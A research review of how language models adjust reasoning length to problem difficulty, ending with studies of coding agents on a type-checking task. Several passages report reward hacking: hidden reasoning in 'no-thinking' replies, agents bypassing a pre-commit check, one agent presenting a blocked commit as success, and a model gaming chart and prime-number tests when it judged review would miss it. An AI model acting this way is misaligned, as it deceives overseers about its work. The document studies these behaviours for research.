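After AutoThink's first training stage, replies classed as no-thinking averaged 10,845 tokens on AIME 2024, against 11,976 for thinking ones. One no-thinking reply, to a problem about the length of a morning walk, contained "Wait", "Alternatively" and a second marker for the end of thinking. This is task gaming, because the model passes the check for not thinking but still does the thinking in its reply.

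A single length limit for all questions works poorly against hidden reasoning in no-thinking replies, because a plain solution to a hard problem can be longer than a full reasoning trace for an easy one. Gan and colleagues set a separate limit for each question. The model's thinking replies contain a reasoning trace followed by a clean solution, and the limit is twice the average length of those solutions. A no-thinking reply over the limit earns a reward of −2 even if it is correct. With this rule, fewer than 10 per cent of no-thinking replies on each test contained hidden reasoning, and total token use was about half that of the starting models.

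AdaCtrl is less exposed to this exploit because its bonus depends on the measured length of the reply, so a long answer tagged "Easy" earns little extra. Xu and colleagues' bonus depends instead on the mode. In one of their examples, the model leaves the trace empty and then writes 2,977 tokens of exploratory working on an AIME problem, including a check against an earlier result. That is still far fewer than the 22,383 tokens from the version that always thinks. The model may also have learned this habit in the first training stage, from no-thinking examples written by another model, so it isn't clear that the bonus caused it.

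### When the supplied tag is wrong

Huang and colleagues came closest to testing false tags when they forced one tag on every problem. This made "Easy" false for nearly all AIME problems and "Hard" false for nearly all GSM8K problems. The table gives the smaller model's accuracy and token use.

| Tag | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's choice | 21.3 (16,890) | 19.2 (15,749) | 74.0 (3,196) | 91.0 (349) |
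| Always "Easy" | 14.6 (1,652) | 10.0 (896) | 70.8 (653) | 90.8 (314) |
| Always "Hard" | 21.7 (17,563) | 22.1 (16,115) | 71.2 (5,960) | 92.6 (2,058) |

The models followed the tag even when it was wrong. A false "Easy" tag shortened AIME replies by more than 90 per cent and reduced the number of correct answers by a third to a half. Accuracy fell more in the larger model, from 34.6 to 15.8 per cent on AIME 2024. A false "Hard" tag made GSM8K replies about six times as long, while accuracy rose slightly in the smaller model and fell slightly in the larger one.

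A false "Hard" did more damage on MATH500. Huang and colleagues took the problems that the smaller model had itself tagged "Easy" and compared its original answers with its answers under a forced "Hard". The longer reasoning corrected 27 wrong answers but spoiled 47 right ones. With the larger model, it corrected 18 and spoiled 38. Some of these changes are chance, because the models sample their words at random, but chance should produce about as many gains as losses, and each model had a net loss of 20 right answers. In 32 of the smaller model's 47 losses, the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it as it kept reasoning.

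AdaCtrl's training ties each tag to a style of solution, so the tag works as an instruction about length. A model could in principle use the problem itself to reject a false tag, but Huang and colleagues did not test whether the model ever detects that a supplied tag is false. They also did not test how it responds when a user wrongly says that a problem is easy in ordinary words instead of with a tag.

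Before training TH2T, Liu and colleagues started the reasoning model's reply with a sentence calling the problem "simple" or "difficult", and sometimes the label was wrong. This reduced length more than a reminder in the prompt did, especially when the label matched the problem. They compared lengths, so the results don't show how a false label affects accuracy.

### Where extra reasoning changes the answer

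Even a correct difficulty label can lead to the wrong amount of reasoning. These methods assume that hard problems benefit from long solutions and that easy ones don't need them. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *To Think or Not to Think*, using three Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH500. They sampled many replies to each question and compared the accuracy of longer and shorter ones.

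Reply length made little difference on easy questions, which the models nearly always solved, or on the hardest, which they nearly always failed. On questions that a model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct replies and lower for shorter or longer ones. The researchers did not set the lengths of these replies, so some may have been long because the model was already going wrong. But when they trained a small model to write less, its accuracy improved on many of the questions it had previously solved 25 to 50 per cent of the time.

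AdaCtrl labels some problems in this group hard and others easy. A problem solved in 5 to 10 of 16 attempts counts as hard, and the model gets no reward for answering it briefly, while one solved in 11 or 12 counts as easy. The "Hard" tag also covers problems the model never solves, on which long replies are mostly wasted.

He and colleagues' alternative, CARE, adjusts rewards for length without estimating difficulty. For each question, it sorts the sampled replies by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. If the shorter half did better, it subtracts a length term from every reply's reward. If the longer half did better, it adds one, and if the halves tie, length doesn't affect the reward. CARE scored up to 4 percentage points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning on a 2026 competition set, and the 4-billion-parameter model used up to 37 per cent fewer tokens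 than before training.

The length reward can switch between favoring short and long replies during training, which may matter because keeping it fixed had side effects. When He and colleagues rewarded the 4-billion-parameter model for short replies throughout, its replies first got shorter and later got longer again, mainly because the wrong ones grew. A constant reward for long replies did lengthen them, but later in training the added text became increasingly repetitive.

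## Whose difficulty counts: human ratings, the model's success rate and its internal signal

AdaCtrl counts a problem as hard when the model being trained often fails it. People may rate the same problem differently, since a model may always solve a competition question that most students fail. A developer who wants the model to reason longer on harder problems has to decide which measure of difficulty to use.

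### Three measures of difficulty

**Human ratings** come from people's judgement of a question or their results on it. The Easy2Hard-Bench collection rates questions from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, on a scale from 0 to 1. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty from which students solved which questions.

**The model's success rate** on a question is the probability that an answer sampled from the model is correct, and the failure rate is one minus this. Researchers estimate the success rate by having the model attempt the question many times. The rate depends on the model as well as the question, so it changes with training and with the effort setting.

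**An internal signal** comes from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that a network computes for each token at each layer. A linear probe turns one such list, h, into a difficulty score:

ŷ = w · h + b.

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on questions with known difficulty labels, then test the probe on questions not used for fitting. The language model doesn't change. In most of these experiments, h comes from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

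A probe trained on human ratings or success rates shows how well the model's activations predict those labels, so it isn't an independent measure of difficulty. Even if the probe is accurate, the model may not use the information the probe finds.

### Human difficulty is easier to read

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models. They scored each probe by rank correlation, which is 1 when the probe puts unseen questions in exactly the same order as the labels and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The best probes reached 0.88 for human difficulty on AMC questions and 0.81 on programming contests. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters reached 0.82 on the AMC. The best probe reached only 0.58 on GSM8K, whose difficulty labels came from the success rates of other language models. On their fitted curve, a tenfold increase in model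 size closed about 10 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on the AMC, but less than 5 per cent on GSM8K.

This comparison changes both the kind of label and the set of questions. The GSM8K labels also describe which questions were hard for other models, not for the model under test. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, removed both problems by training probes to predict human difficulty and the model's own success rate on the same AMC questions. As a baseline, they predicted each label from the words in the question alone.

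| Model | Human difficulty: probe | Human difficulty: words only | Own success: probe | Own success: words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

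Human difficulty was still easier to read from the model's activations, but much of it is visible in the wording of the question. In the last three rows, predictions from words alone got worse almost as fast as predictions from activations, so the success rate itself had probably become harder to predict. For gpt-oss-20b, the researchers estimated it from only five attempts per question, and a question that the model solves 90 per cent of the time has a 59 per cent chance of a perfect score in five attempts. As more questions approach that level, their order depends increasingly on chance.

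At every effort level, however, the probe trained on gpt-oss-20b's own results was better than the human ratings at predicting which questions the model would get wrong. Lugoloobi and colleagues used such probes to send each question to whichever of five models and settings offered the best balance of expected success and cost. On the MATH collection, this matched the 92 per cent accuracy of always using gpt-oss-20b at high effort and cost 70 per cent less.

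A model can contain information about how difficult people find a question without being able to report it. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to estimate how hard students would find questions in several subjects. The models' estimates agreed with one another more than with the students' results. Telling a model to imagine a student of a particular ability didn't fix this mismatch, and strong performance on the questions often made the estimates worse.

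### What happens to the signal during training

Lugoloobi and Russell also tracked the probes during one run of reinforcement learning that trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.7 to 76.2 per cent. Probes for human difficulty on the AMC held steady or improved, while probes for the GSM8K labels lost up to half their accuracy in the early and middle layers.

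The researchers then removed the overall training trend from both probe quality and test accuracy. Checkpoints with better probes for human difficulty still had higher test accuracy (a slope of +6.66), while those with better probes for the GSM8K labels had slightly lower accuracy (a slope of −0.63). They conclude that human ratings provide a stable signal that reinforcement learning strengthens. The evidence is a correlation within a single run, and neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model. The GSM8K labels also reflected what a set of older models had found hard and weren't updated as this model improved. A success rate measured repeatedly from the model's own attempts during training might have behaved differently.

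### Pushing the model towards "easy"

If the probe's weights point from easy to hard in activation space, a researcher can steer the model by moving its activations along that line and observe the output. Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as it answered MATH500 questions, with strengths from −3 (towards easy) to +3 (towards hard). Steering towards easy shortened the outputs and raised accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions. Steering towards hard lengthened the outputs and mostly lowered accuracy, although a strength of +1 raised it on hard questions.

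In one example, the task is to find how many positive numbers add up to 96 if their squares add up to 144 and their cubes to 216. The unsteered model repeated a fragment of a word until it reached the length limit. With a push of −3, the model wrote a short solution with some Python code and gave the correct answer, 64.

This small model often fell into loops, and steering it towards easy made it write more code and loop less. The example suggests that this is why shorter answers were better. The benefit may therefore come from a change in the style of the answer rather than in the model's judgement of difficulty. The researchers steered only this model and warn that the effect may be specific to it.

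Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of the network that produce the signal. Each attention layer contains several heads, which combine information from earlier tokens in parallel. The researchers trained a probe on human ratings from DeepMath. They then tested each head in a layer by silencing the others and measuring how its output scored on the probe. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, heads 10 to 13 responded mainly to easy problems and heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 to hard ones.

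They then doubled the output of the "hard" heads and cut the output of the "easy" heads to a tenth. For problems that people rated 3, this raised the probe's average estimate from 2.7 to 3.8, and the opposite change lowered it to 1.6. The researchers had chosen the heads for their effect on the same probe, so these results confirm the calculation more than they explain behaviour.

Making problems rated 3 to 5 appear harder shortened the model's answers by 3 to 15 per cent, which conflicts with the steering result. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model gives up early on problems it finds hard. The two experiments changed different models in different places, and many of the long outputs in the steering experiment were loops, so there is no reason to expect the same rule to hold in both. The pattern of heads also varies between models. It reversed for heads 10 to 13 in a version of the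 model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and Llama 3.1 8B had no clear pattern.

### Why an audio study prefers the model's own difficulty

Sheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Think Smart, Not Hard*, studied models that answer questions about sound, music and speech. They found that the models reasoned longer on questions that were harder for them. When humans rated the difficulty, however, the models reasoned least on medium questions and longer on easy and hard ones. The researchers argue that training should use how difficult each question is for the model, and keep updating that measure.

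Their accuracy figures explain much of this odd pattern. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each human label on their main test, MMAU:

| Model | "Easy" | "Medium" | "Hard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 54.3 | 72.0 | 41.4 |
| Kimi-Audio | 50.4 | 75.9 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.3 | 77.6 | 55.6 |

For these models, the "medium" questions were the easiest, so it makes sense that they got the shortest reasoning.

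On the AMC, human and model difficulty overlap much more. For gpt-oss-20b, the difficulty predicted by the probe for the model's own success correlated with the human ratings at about 0.65 at low effort and about 0.45 at high effort. Reasoning length there increased with both human difficulty and the model's failure rate. Lugoloobi and colleagues interpret this as length following human difficulty rather than the model's chance of failure, but the two trends alone can't separate those explanations. The audio result and the probe results can both hold, because human difficulty can be easy to read from a model's activations even on questions where it is a poor predictor of whether that model will succeed.

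Studies of human response times also suggest that the match between human and model difficulty depends on the task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that models used more reasoning tokens on questions where people took longer to choose an explanation, even after correcting for question length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general correspondence on questions about invented words.

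The researchers disagree mainly about which difficulty label to use in training. Lugoloobi and Russell favour human ratings because they are stable. The later paper by Lugoloobi and colleagues warns that human labels may increasingly misdescribe which tasks are hard for models, which is closer to the audio researchers' position. None of these studies trained the same model once with each label and compared the results.

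Sheng and colleagues did train with the model's own difficulty. Their program samples eight answers to each question and calls it easy if at least six are correct, medium for three to five, and hard for fewer. An answer then earns

± exp(−k × length),

with a plus sign if it is correct and a minus sign if it is wrong. Length is a fraction of the maximum, and k is larger for easy questions, so a long correct answer loses more of its reward on an easy question than on a hard one.

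With Qwen2.5-Omni, this method scored 70.2 per cent on MMAU, compared with 69.4 for ordinary reinforcement learning and at most 69.6 when k was the same for every question. The gap between adaptive and fixed k is about six questions in 1,000. On a harder test, MMAR, the adaptive version scored 61.2 per cent, below the 62.2 of the best fixed k. The researchers attribute this to noise in the eight attempts. An alternative that estimates difficulty from how widely the model spreads its attention over the audio scored 62.9. The case for updating the model's own success rate is plausible, but these results give it little support.

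### Where longer reasoning helps

The questions on which He and colleagues found that reasoning length matters are those a model solves 25 to 75 per cent of the time, and there are few of them. With 64 attempts at each of the 500 questions in MATH500, Qwen3-4B solved 416 more than 75 per cent of the time and 64 at most 25 per cent of the time, leaving 20 in between. The other two Qwen3 models had 36 and 23 in that range. The link between length and accuracy was broadly similar in Gemma and Llama models, though less clear in some.

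A rule that gives harder questions longer reasoning therefore adds the most reasoning where it helps least. Qwen3-4B never solved 26 of its 64 hard questions in 64 attempts. Sheng and colleagues' reward makes this worse, because the penalty for a wrong answer shrinks as the answer gets longer. With k = 2, a wrong answer at a tenth of the maximum length gets a reward of −0.82, and one at half the maximum gets −0.37. When all eight attempts fail, their rewards differ only by length, so training favours the longest wrong answer.

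Using human ratings in such a rule would also waste effort on questions that people find hard but the model reliably solves. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that gpt-oss-20b already writes longer reasoning for these questions.

He and colleagues compared CARE, which checks whether longer or shorter answers to each question are more often correct, with two methods that adjust length to difficulty. ALP penalises length more on questions the model often solves. DAST estimates a token budget from difficulty. The figures are averages over four mathematics tests for Qwen3-4B:

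| Training | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 11,078 |
| Reward for correctness only | 54.8 | 7,767 |
| ALP | 54.9 | 7,389 |
| DAST | 44.1 | 11,811 |
| CARE | 57.4 | 6,907 |

DAST did worse than no training, while ALP came close to CARE with the 8-billion-parameter model (58.8 against 59.6 per cent). So a method that adjusts to difficulty can do little harm if it only relaxes the pressure to be brief. The comparison comes from CARE's own developers, and DAST might do better with other settings.

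Whether a question is "hopeless" also depends on the model and the limits it runs under. He and colleagues capped reasoning at 16,384 tokens, and the model might solve some of the questions it always failed if it had far more. They left the never-solved questions out of the length comparison because it requires correct answers.

### Updating the estimate while the model reasons

All the methods so far assign each question a single difficulty. In *DyCon*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate the difficulty again after every reasoning step, where a step ends at a blank line. When they asked models to rate the remaining difficulty from 1 to 3 after each step, the average rating fell as the reasoning progressed.

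DyCon doesn't train the language model. It fits a linear probe to the reasoning traces for 600 problems from MATH, using the number of tokens left in the trace as the measure of difficulty. The program takes the logarithm of that number and rescales it to between 0 and 1. During use, the probe produces an estimate d at each step, and the program lowers the scores (logits) of words that begin a new round of checking, such as "Wait". If such a word's score is m above the average for all words, the reduction is

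(1 − d) × m when d is below a threshold, and (1 − d) × √m otherwise.

If m is 9 and d is 0.2, which is below the threshold, the score falls by 7.2, and the odds of the word fall by a factor of about 1,300. If d is instead 0.8, which is above the threshold, the score falls by only 0.6, and the odds fall by a little less than half.

Remaining length differs in meaning from the versions of difficulty above. Unlike a problem's human rating, it changes as someone solves the problem. When Lee and colleagues applied their probe for human ratings at several points in a solution, its estimate hardly moved until the very end. Remaining length also counts needless checking as difficulty, because the traces used to build its probe include such checking.

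The table gives accuracy in per cent, with average tokens in brackets:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 90.6 (1,214) | 92.0 (3,955) | 50.0 (13,008) |
| With DyCon | 91.1 (880) | 92.0 (3,216) | 53.3 (10,906) |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.3 (1,693) | 95.0 (4,962) | 76.7 (12,746) |
| With DyCon | 96.3 (1,166) | 95.0 (3,645) | 76.7 (10,536) |
| QwQ-32B | 96.8 (1,505) | 96.0 (4,267) | 73.3 (13,364) |
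| With DyCon | 96.8 (995) | 95.8 (3,345) | 73.3 (12,794) |

Accuracy was practically unchanged, since one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. The same probes, fitted only to mathematics, also shortened answers to science, programming and general knowledge questions. On graduate-level science questions, the 7-billion-parameter model used 29 per cent fewer tokens and its accuracy rose from 38.4 to 47.0 per cent. Accuracy stayed about the same for the two larger models in the table.

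Tu and colleagues tested whether the estimate mattered by replacing it with a constant. The 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy fell to 33.3 per cent, with an average of 7,738 tokens. This shows that strong suppression on every question lowers accuracy. But the constant also removed more text overall and was the same for all questions, so the test doesn't show whether re-estimating at each step is better than estimating once per question at the start.

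DyCon still allows more reasoning on problems it rates as harder. It saved 27 to 34 per cent of tokens on GSM8K across four models, but only 4 to 17 per cent on AIME 2024. If the model can't solve a problem and the difficulty estimate is high, DyCon barely limits the checking words, so it can do little to stop a long failed attempt.

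## Coding agents facing a larger task and a stated grading rule

A model can misjudge a hard problem by making a long failed attempt or by giving up before it tries. A 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum with much discussion of AI, reported an experiment on whether a coding agent cheats more, or just quits sooner, as a task gets bigger. The agent was a language model that issues commands one at a time and receives the result of each. The experimenters varied the task and the prompt and recorded what the agent did, without training it to use any label.

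### Ten, 51 and 258 errors

The agent worked on a small Python package. It had to write a check that runs before every commit (a saved change to the code), and then make a commit that passed. The check used mypy, a program that finds type errors, such as a missing declaration of what kind of data a function accepts. The package already contained type errors, so a working check blocked the commit. The agent's instructions were to fix any errors that came up, but it could instead bypass the check or quit.

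The model was Qwen-3-Coder-30B, which doesn't write a reasoning trace. The experimenters ran it 100 times at each of three error counts and graded the files and commits it left behind, not its own account of the work.

| Outcome, of 100 runs | 10 errors | 51 errors | 258 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the code and committed | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Committed by bypassing the check | 25 | 33 | 22 |
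| Quit after some editing | 57 | 14 | 5 |
| Quit without a single edit | 1 | 50 | 71 |
| Neither committed nor quit | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The number of runs in which the agent quit rose from 58 to 64 to 76 as the number of errors rose from 10 to 51 to 258. Chance alone would produce a difference of 18 runs about once in a hundred comparisons. What the agent did before quitting changed far more. At 10 errors, it had made no edits in only 2 per cent of the runs it quit, compared with 78 per cent at 51 errors and 93 per cent at 258. The median length of these runs was 56 steps at 10 errors and 17 at 258.

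The rate of bypassing shows no clear trend. The experimenters estimate that they could have detected a change of about 19 percentage points, so they could have missed a moderate rise. Reliably detecting a rise from 25 to 35 per cent, for example, would take more than 300 runs per condition. Among runs that ended in a commit, the share that bypassed the check rose from 63 to 100 per cent on the larger task, because the honest commits disappeared. Someone reviewing only finished commits would have much less reason to trust those from the larger task, even though the agent did not clearly cheat more often.

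Agents that quit were not always candid about it either. In one run with 258 errors, the agent installed the check, tried to commit and was blocked. It then reported the block as proof that the check worked, and presented the task as done. This is close to task gaming, but the run was graded as abandonment.

### A promise of partial credit

For the second part, the experimenters kept the 258 errors and added a paragraph about grading to the prompt, though they never gave any reward. In one version, a commit that passed the check would earn full credit and partial fixes would earn nothing. In the other, the score would equal the share of errors fixed, even without a commit.

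When the prompt said grading was all-or-nothing, 1 run in 100 began a repair that mypy verified, compared with 41 when it promised proportional credit. The original prompt, which didn't mention grading, led to 2 such runs, so the promise of partial credit accounts for nearly all of the difference. Twelve runs bypassed the check under each grading rule.

None of the 41 runs finished the job. One scored 0.996, with the error count down from 258 to 1, but the remaining error was a syntax error. Mypy normally stops at a syntax error without checking the rest of the code, and the agent wrote that type errors remained throughout, so the score probably overstates how much it fixed. The run still involved much more work than quitting at step 17.

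### What else changed with the count and the text

The experimenters describe early quitting as a reflex triggered by a high error count, and say the agent doesn't estimate the work involved. The experiment can't establish this. Each extra error needed about one more line of repair, so the count was a fairly good estimate of the work, and an agent that had calculated the effort carefully might also have quit early.

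The claim is harder to test because this model has no reasoning trace. The agent never wrote down an estimate, but it had nowhere to write one before acting. Its visible comments are a poor guide anyway, because it mentioned grading in 19 of the 100 all-or-nothing runs but in only 7 of the partial-credit runs, where grading had the larger effect. The second part of the experiment also counts against a simple reflex, since the same 258 errors led the agent to quit under one paragraph and to make repairs under another.

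The program also stopped every run after 100 steps, which the experimenters say is too few to repair 258 errors. Most of the runs in which the agent quit ended long before this cap, so the cap didn't directly cause it to quit. But the cap made success on the largest task practically impossible, so the experiment can't show what the agent would have achieved by continuing. Under partial credit, 18 runs reached the cap in the middle of a repair.

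In the original prompt, the agent had to fix errors before it could make the commit. Under the partial-credit text, the score is just the number of errors fixed, and a commit isn't necessary. The agent may have responded to a clearer or easier task rather than to the promise of credit.

Other experiments with stated scoring rules have the same problem. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), the prompt gives 1 point for a correct answer, −9 for a wrong one, and 0 for "cannot solve". Answering has a positive expected score only if the chance p of being right satisfies p − 9(1 − p) > 0, which means p above 0.9. The paper notes that stating this rule also reminds the model that it can decline, so the effect of the rule combines the effects of the payoff and the reminder.

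*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of the prompt's wording from the effect of the stakes. It tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters under a rule that awards 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and t for an abstention. A model that follows the rule should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t, so a higher t should produce more abstentions. With t at 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points.

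### A cleaner test of stated difficulty

A better experiment would use one package with, for example, 51 errors and change only whether the prompt claims about 10 errors, about 50, about 250, or gives no number. The check would have to print errors in small batches so that the agent couldn't read the true count from its first run of mypy. A second set of runs would keep the claim fixed and vary the real number. If early quitting depended on the claimed number rather than the real one, the agent would be responding to perceived difficulty.

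The number of errors can also vary separately from the effort needed to fix them. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) found that the accuracy of agents with tools stayed mostly constant as tasks grew, partly because an agent can sometimes write a script that handles any number of items. A package with 258 identical errors that one script could repair would look as large as the original but require much less work. If the agent still quit without making an edit, that would support the experimenters' account of quitting as a reflex.

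A control prompt based on Moon's design could test the effect of the grading rule by asking the agent to fix as many errors as it can, without mentioning credit. If about 40 runs in 100 still began a repair, the promise of credit would not be needed to explain the result. Other versions could vary only the points for each error. These tests would need a higher step limit and at least one model that writes a reasoning trace.

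### What the earlier post found about motive

The experiment borrowed its task from a longer Alignment Forum post about why models game tasks. The earlier researchers mainly studied DeepSeek v4 Pro. On the version with 258 errors, that model left them unfixed in 69 of 100 runs and apparently repaired them in the other 31. Qwen-3-Coder-30B never repaired them. The prompts and limits were not identical, but the comparison suggests that fixing 258 errors was hard for DeepSeek and impossible for Qwen.

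The researchers' clearest evidence on motive comes from a task that required the agent to draw charts faster without changing how they looked. In one run, DeepSeek v4 Pro reached the target time by changing the charts, and noted in its reasoning trace that the automatic review would miss this because one test was switched off. The researchers restarted the run many times from just before the decision. When they inserted a notice that the test was working again, the agent stopped gaming the task. A notice that the test was still off had little effect. This shows that the chance of detection can influence whether the agent games the task, though such gaming was rare to begin with, at 2 runs in 77.

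The model's statements of motive were less informative. In another task, the agent had to write a function that identifies prime numbers, but one of the six tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. DeepSeek v4 Pro sometimes decided on the honest solution, then wrote that it wanted to pass and gamed the test. The researchers repeatedly replaced such sentences with alternatives. Keeping the original sentence raised the rate of gaming by about 5 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from −1 to 11. The model may well have already been moving toward gaming the test when it wrote that it wanted to pass.

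On the prime-number task, the model gamed the tests more than ten times as often when a single failed test reduced the whole score to zero as when it earned partial credit for each test passed. In the later experiment, on the type-error task, bypassing remained at 12 runs in 100 with partial credit. The two experiments used different models, and they also differed in how much work it took to earn partial credit. An honest prime-number program already passed five of the six tests, so it earned partial credit with no extra work. In the type-error task, agents had to do a lot more work to earn it.

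The earlier researchers left open whether models try less on tasks they are averse to, which the later experiment was meant to answer. The earlier researchers did lengthen one task by asking the agent to trace a setting through a chain of up to 100 files, and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept tracing as the chain grew. They also found that DeepSeek v4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash often kept optimising the charts after being told that the work would be deleted and nothing more was needed.

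*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found similar persistence on a larger scale. The study collected 19,371 attempts by eight frontier models at repair tasks with added obstacles that only outside help could remove. Nearly every run that needed help gathered enough evidence to show it, yet 34.0 per cent used up their whole budget. Giving the agent a tool for requesting help cut that to 6.7 per cent. Coding agents therefore do not quit early as a general rule, and having an acceptable way to stop can matter as much as the size of the task.

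### Difficulty and gaming in other tests

The flat rate of bypassing doesn't seem general either. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, each at five levels of difficulty with known loopholes available. Cheating rose steadily with difficulty for most combinations of model and game, though each combination had only ten games per level. In long programming tasks, *SpecBench* (2026) measured a reward-hacking gap that grew with program size. For every tenfold increase in lines of code, the gap in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

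Early quitting may explain part of the disagreement. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, used everyday stories to find a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a task going badly. On hard or impossible programming tasks, the signal along this direction rose as failures accumulated and in the turns before the model cheated. Subtracting a moderate amount of it reduced cheating in Qwen3.6-27B. An agent that quits at step 17 after running the check twice has accumulated few failures, so it may stop before cheating becomes likely. Nobody has measured this signal in the type-error task, and its link to cheating varies between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, it distinguished cheating runs from honest successes but not from honest failures.

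### Effort when the difficulty is hidden

Economists have a standard account of when an agent, meaning a person or a firm, should work. Suppose success is worth v, effort costs c, and effort raises the chance of success by Δ. Effort pays when

v × Δ > c, or equivalently Δ > c/v.

The effect of effort on the chance of success is what matters, and a harder task can increase or reduce that effect. Revision helps a student most near the pass mark, because a very able student passes an easy exam without revising and a weak one fails a hard exam despite it.

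Izgarshev and Lukyanov (2025), in *Diagnostic Feedback under Hidden Task Difficulty*, build a model on this idea. A task is easy or difficult, an agent has low or high ability, and the agent knows neither. In their numerical example, effort raises the chance of success by these amounts:

| | Low ability | High ability |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Difficult task | 0.2 | 0.8 |

An agent works only if it expects effort to add more than the threshold c/v, which is 0.5 here, and 20 per cent of tasks are difficult. If 90 per cent of agents have high ability, effort adds an average of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 on an easy task and 0.74 on a difficult one. An agent who doesn't know the difficulty expects effort to add 0.8 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.356, which is below the threshold, so it does no work. The same agent works if told that the task is difficult, because 0.74 is above the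 threshold.

Izgarshev and Lukyanov show that their results reverse when low ability is common. If only 10 per cent of agents have high ability and the other numbers stay the same, effort adds 0.74 on an easy task, 0.26 on a difficult one, and 0.644 when the difficulty is hidden. The agent then works until someone discloses that the task is difficult, whereas the same disclosure raises effort when high ability is common.

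The model also shows why a bare announcement might not work. In the first population, an evaluator who benefits from effort but doesn't pay for it would call every task difficult, so the agent has no reason to believe the announcement. An ability test that costs the evaluator 0.4 is more convincing. On a difficult task, the test leads the 90 per cent with high ability to work, for a net gain of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.32. On an easy task, buying the test to create the same impression would give the evaluator a net loss of 0.22 (0.9 × 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.22). Paying for the test therefore reveals that the task is difficult. The coding agent could count the errors itself, so it didn't have to take anyone's word.

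The timing of disclosure can matter too. *Moving the Goalposts* (Ely and Szydlowski, 2020) studies a principal who knows how long a task will take. The best policy is to make the agent optimistic at first that the task is easy, and to disclose that it is hard only once the agent has done enough work to be near the end. Mypy, by contrast, listed all 258 errors at the start. According to *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard*, hiding information can increase effort when performance is measured as all or nothing, but an uninformed agent costs more to motivate.

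### How partial credit changes the sum

In an invented example that applies the same reasoning to the type errors, a full score is worth 1, a whole session of repair subtracts 0.30, and bypassing the check subtracts nothing. An agent that attempts the repair has a 5 per cent chance of fixing all 258 errors, and otherwise fixes 40 per cent of them on average. Bypassing the check earns full credit one time in ten.

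| Choice | All-or-nothing credit | Proportional credit |
|---|---|---|
| Quit at once | 0 | 0 |
| Bypass the check | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Repair | 0.05 − 0.30 = −0.25 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.13 |

Repair is the worst choice under all-or-nothing credit, because fixing 257 of the 258 errors earns no more than fixing none. It becomes the best choice when credit is proportional, since each fix then earns 1/258 whatever happens later. The rise from 1 to 41 runs fits this explanation.

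The rate of bypassing fits less well. Proportional credit makes honest work more attractive than bypassing, so an agent that compared expected scores would bypass less often, but the rate stayed at 12 in 100. With samples of this size, the experiment could have missed a fall of several percentage points. On the prime-number task, gaming did fall sharply under partial credit, as it would if the model compared expected scores. But the amount of partial credit made little difference there, and if anything the model gamed less when the credit was smaller. The model seems to have been distinguishing total failure from some success more than comparing expected scores.

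Applying this economic model to language models is an interpretation that none of the economists propose. An agent like Qwen-3-Coder-30B has no obvious equivalent of the cost c, since it doesn't get tired or pay for its steps. Training may have given it habits that resemble a cost, but the experiment doesn't measure them. There is also direct evidence that some models don't make the comparison the theory requires. In one of Moon's tests, the prompt gave the model both the chance that its answer was correct and the threshold for answering. On a scale where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the 12 small models averaged 0.037. Larger models may do better, since four frontier models in an earlier study abstained more as the threshold rose.

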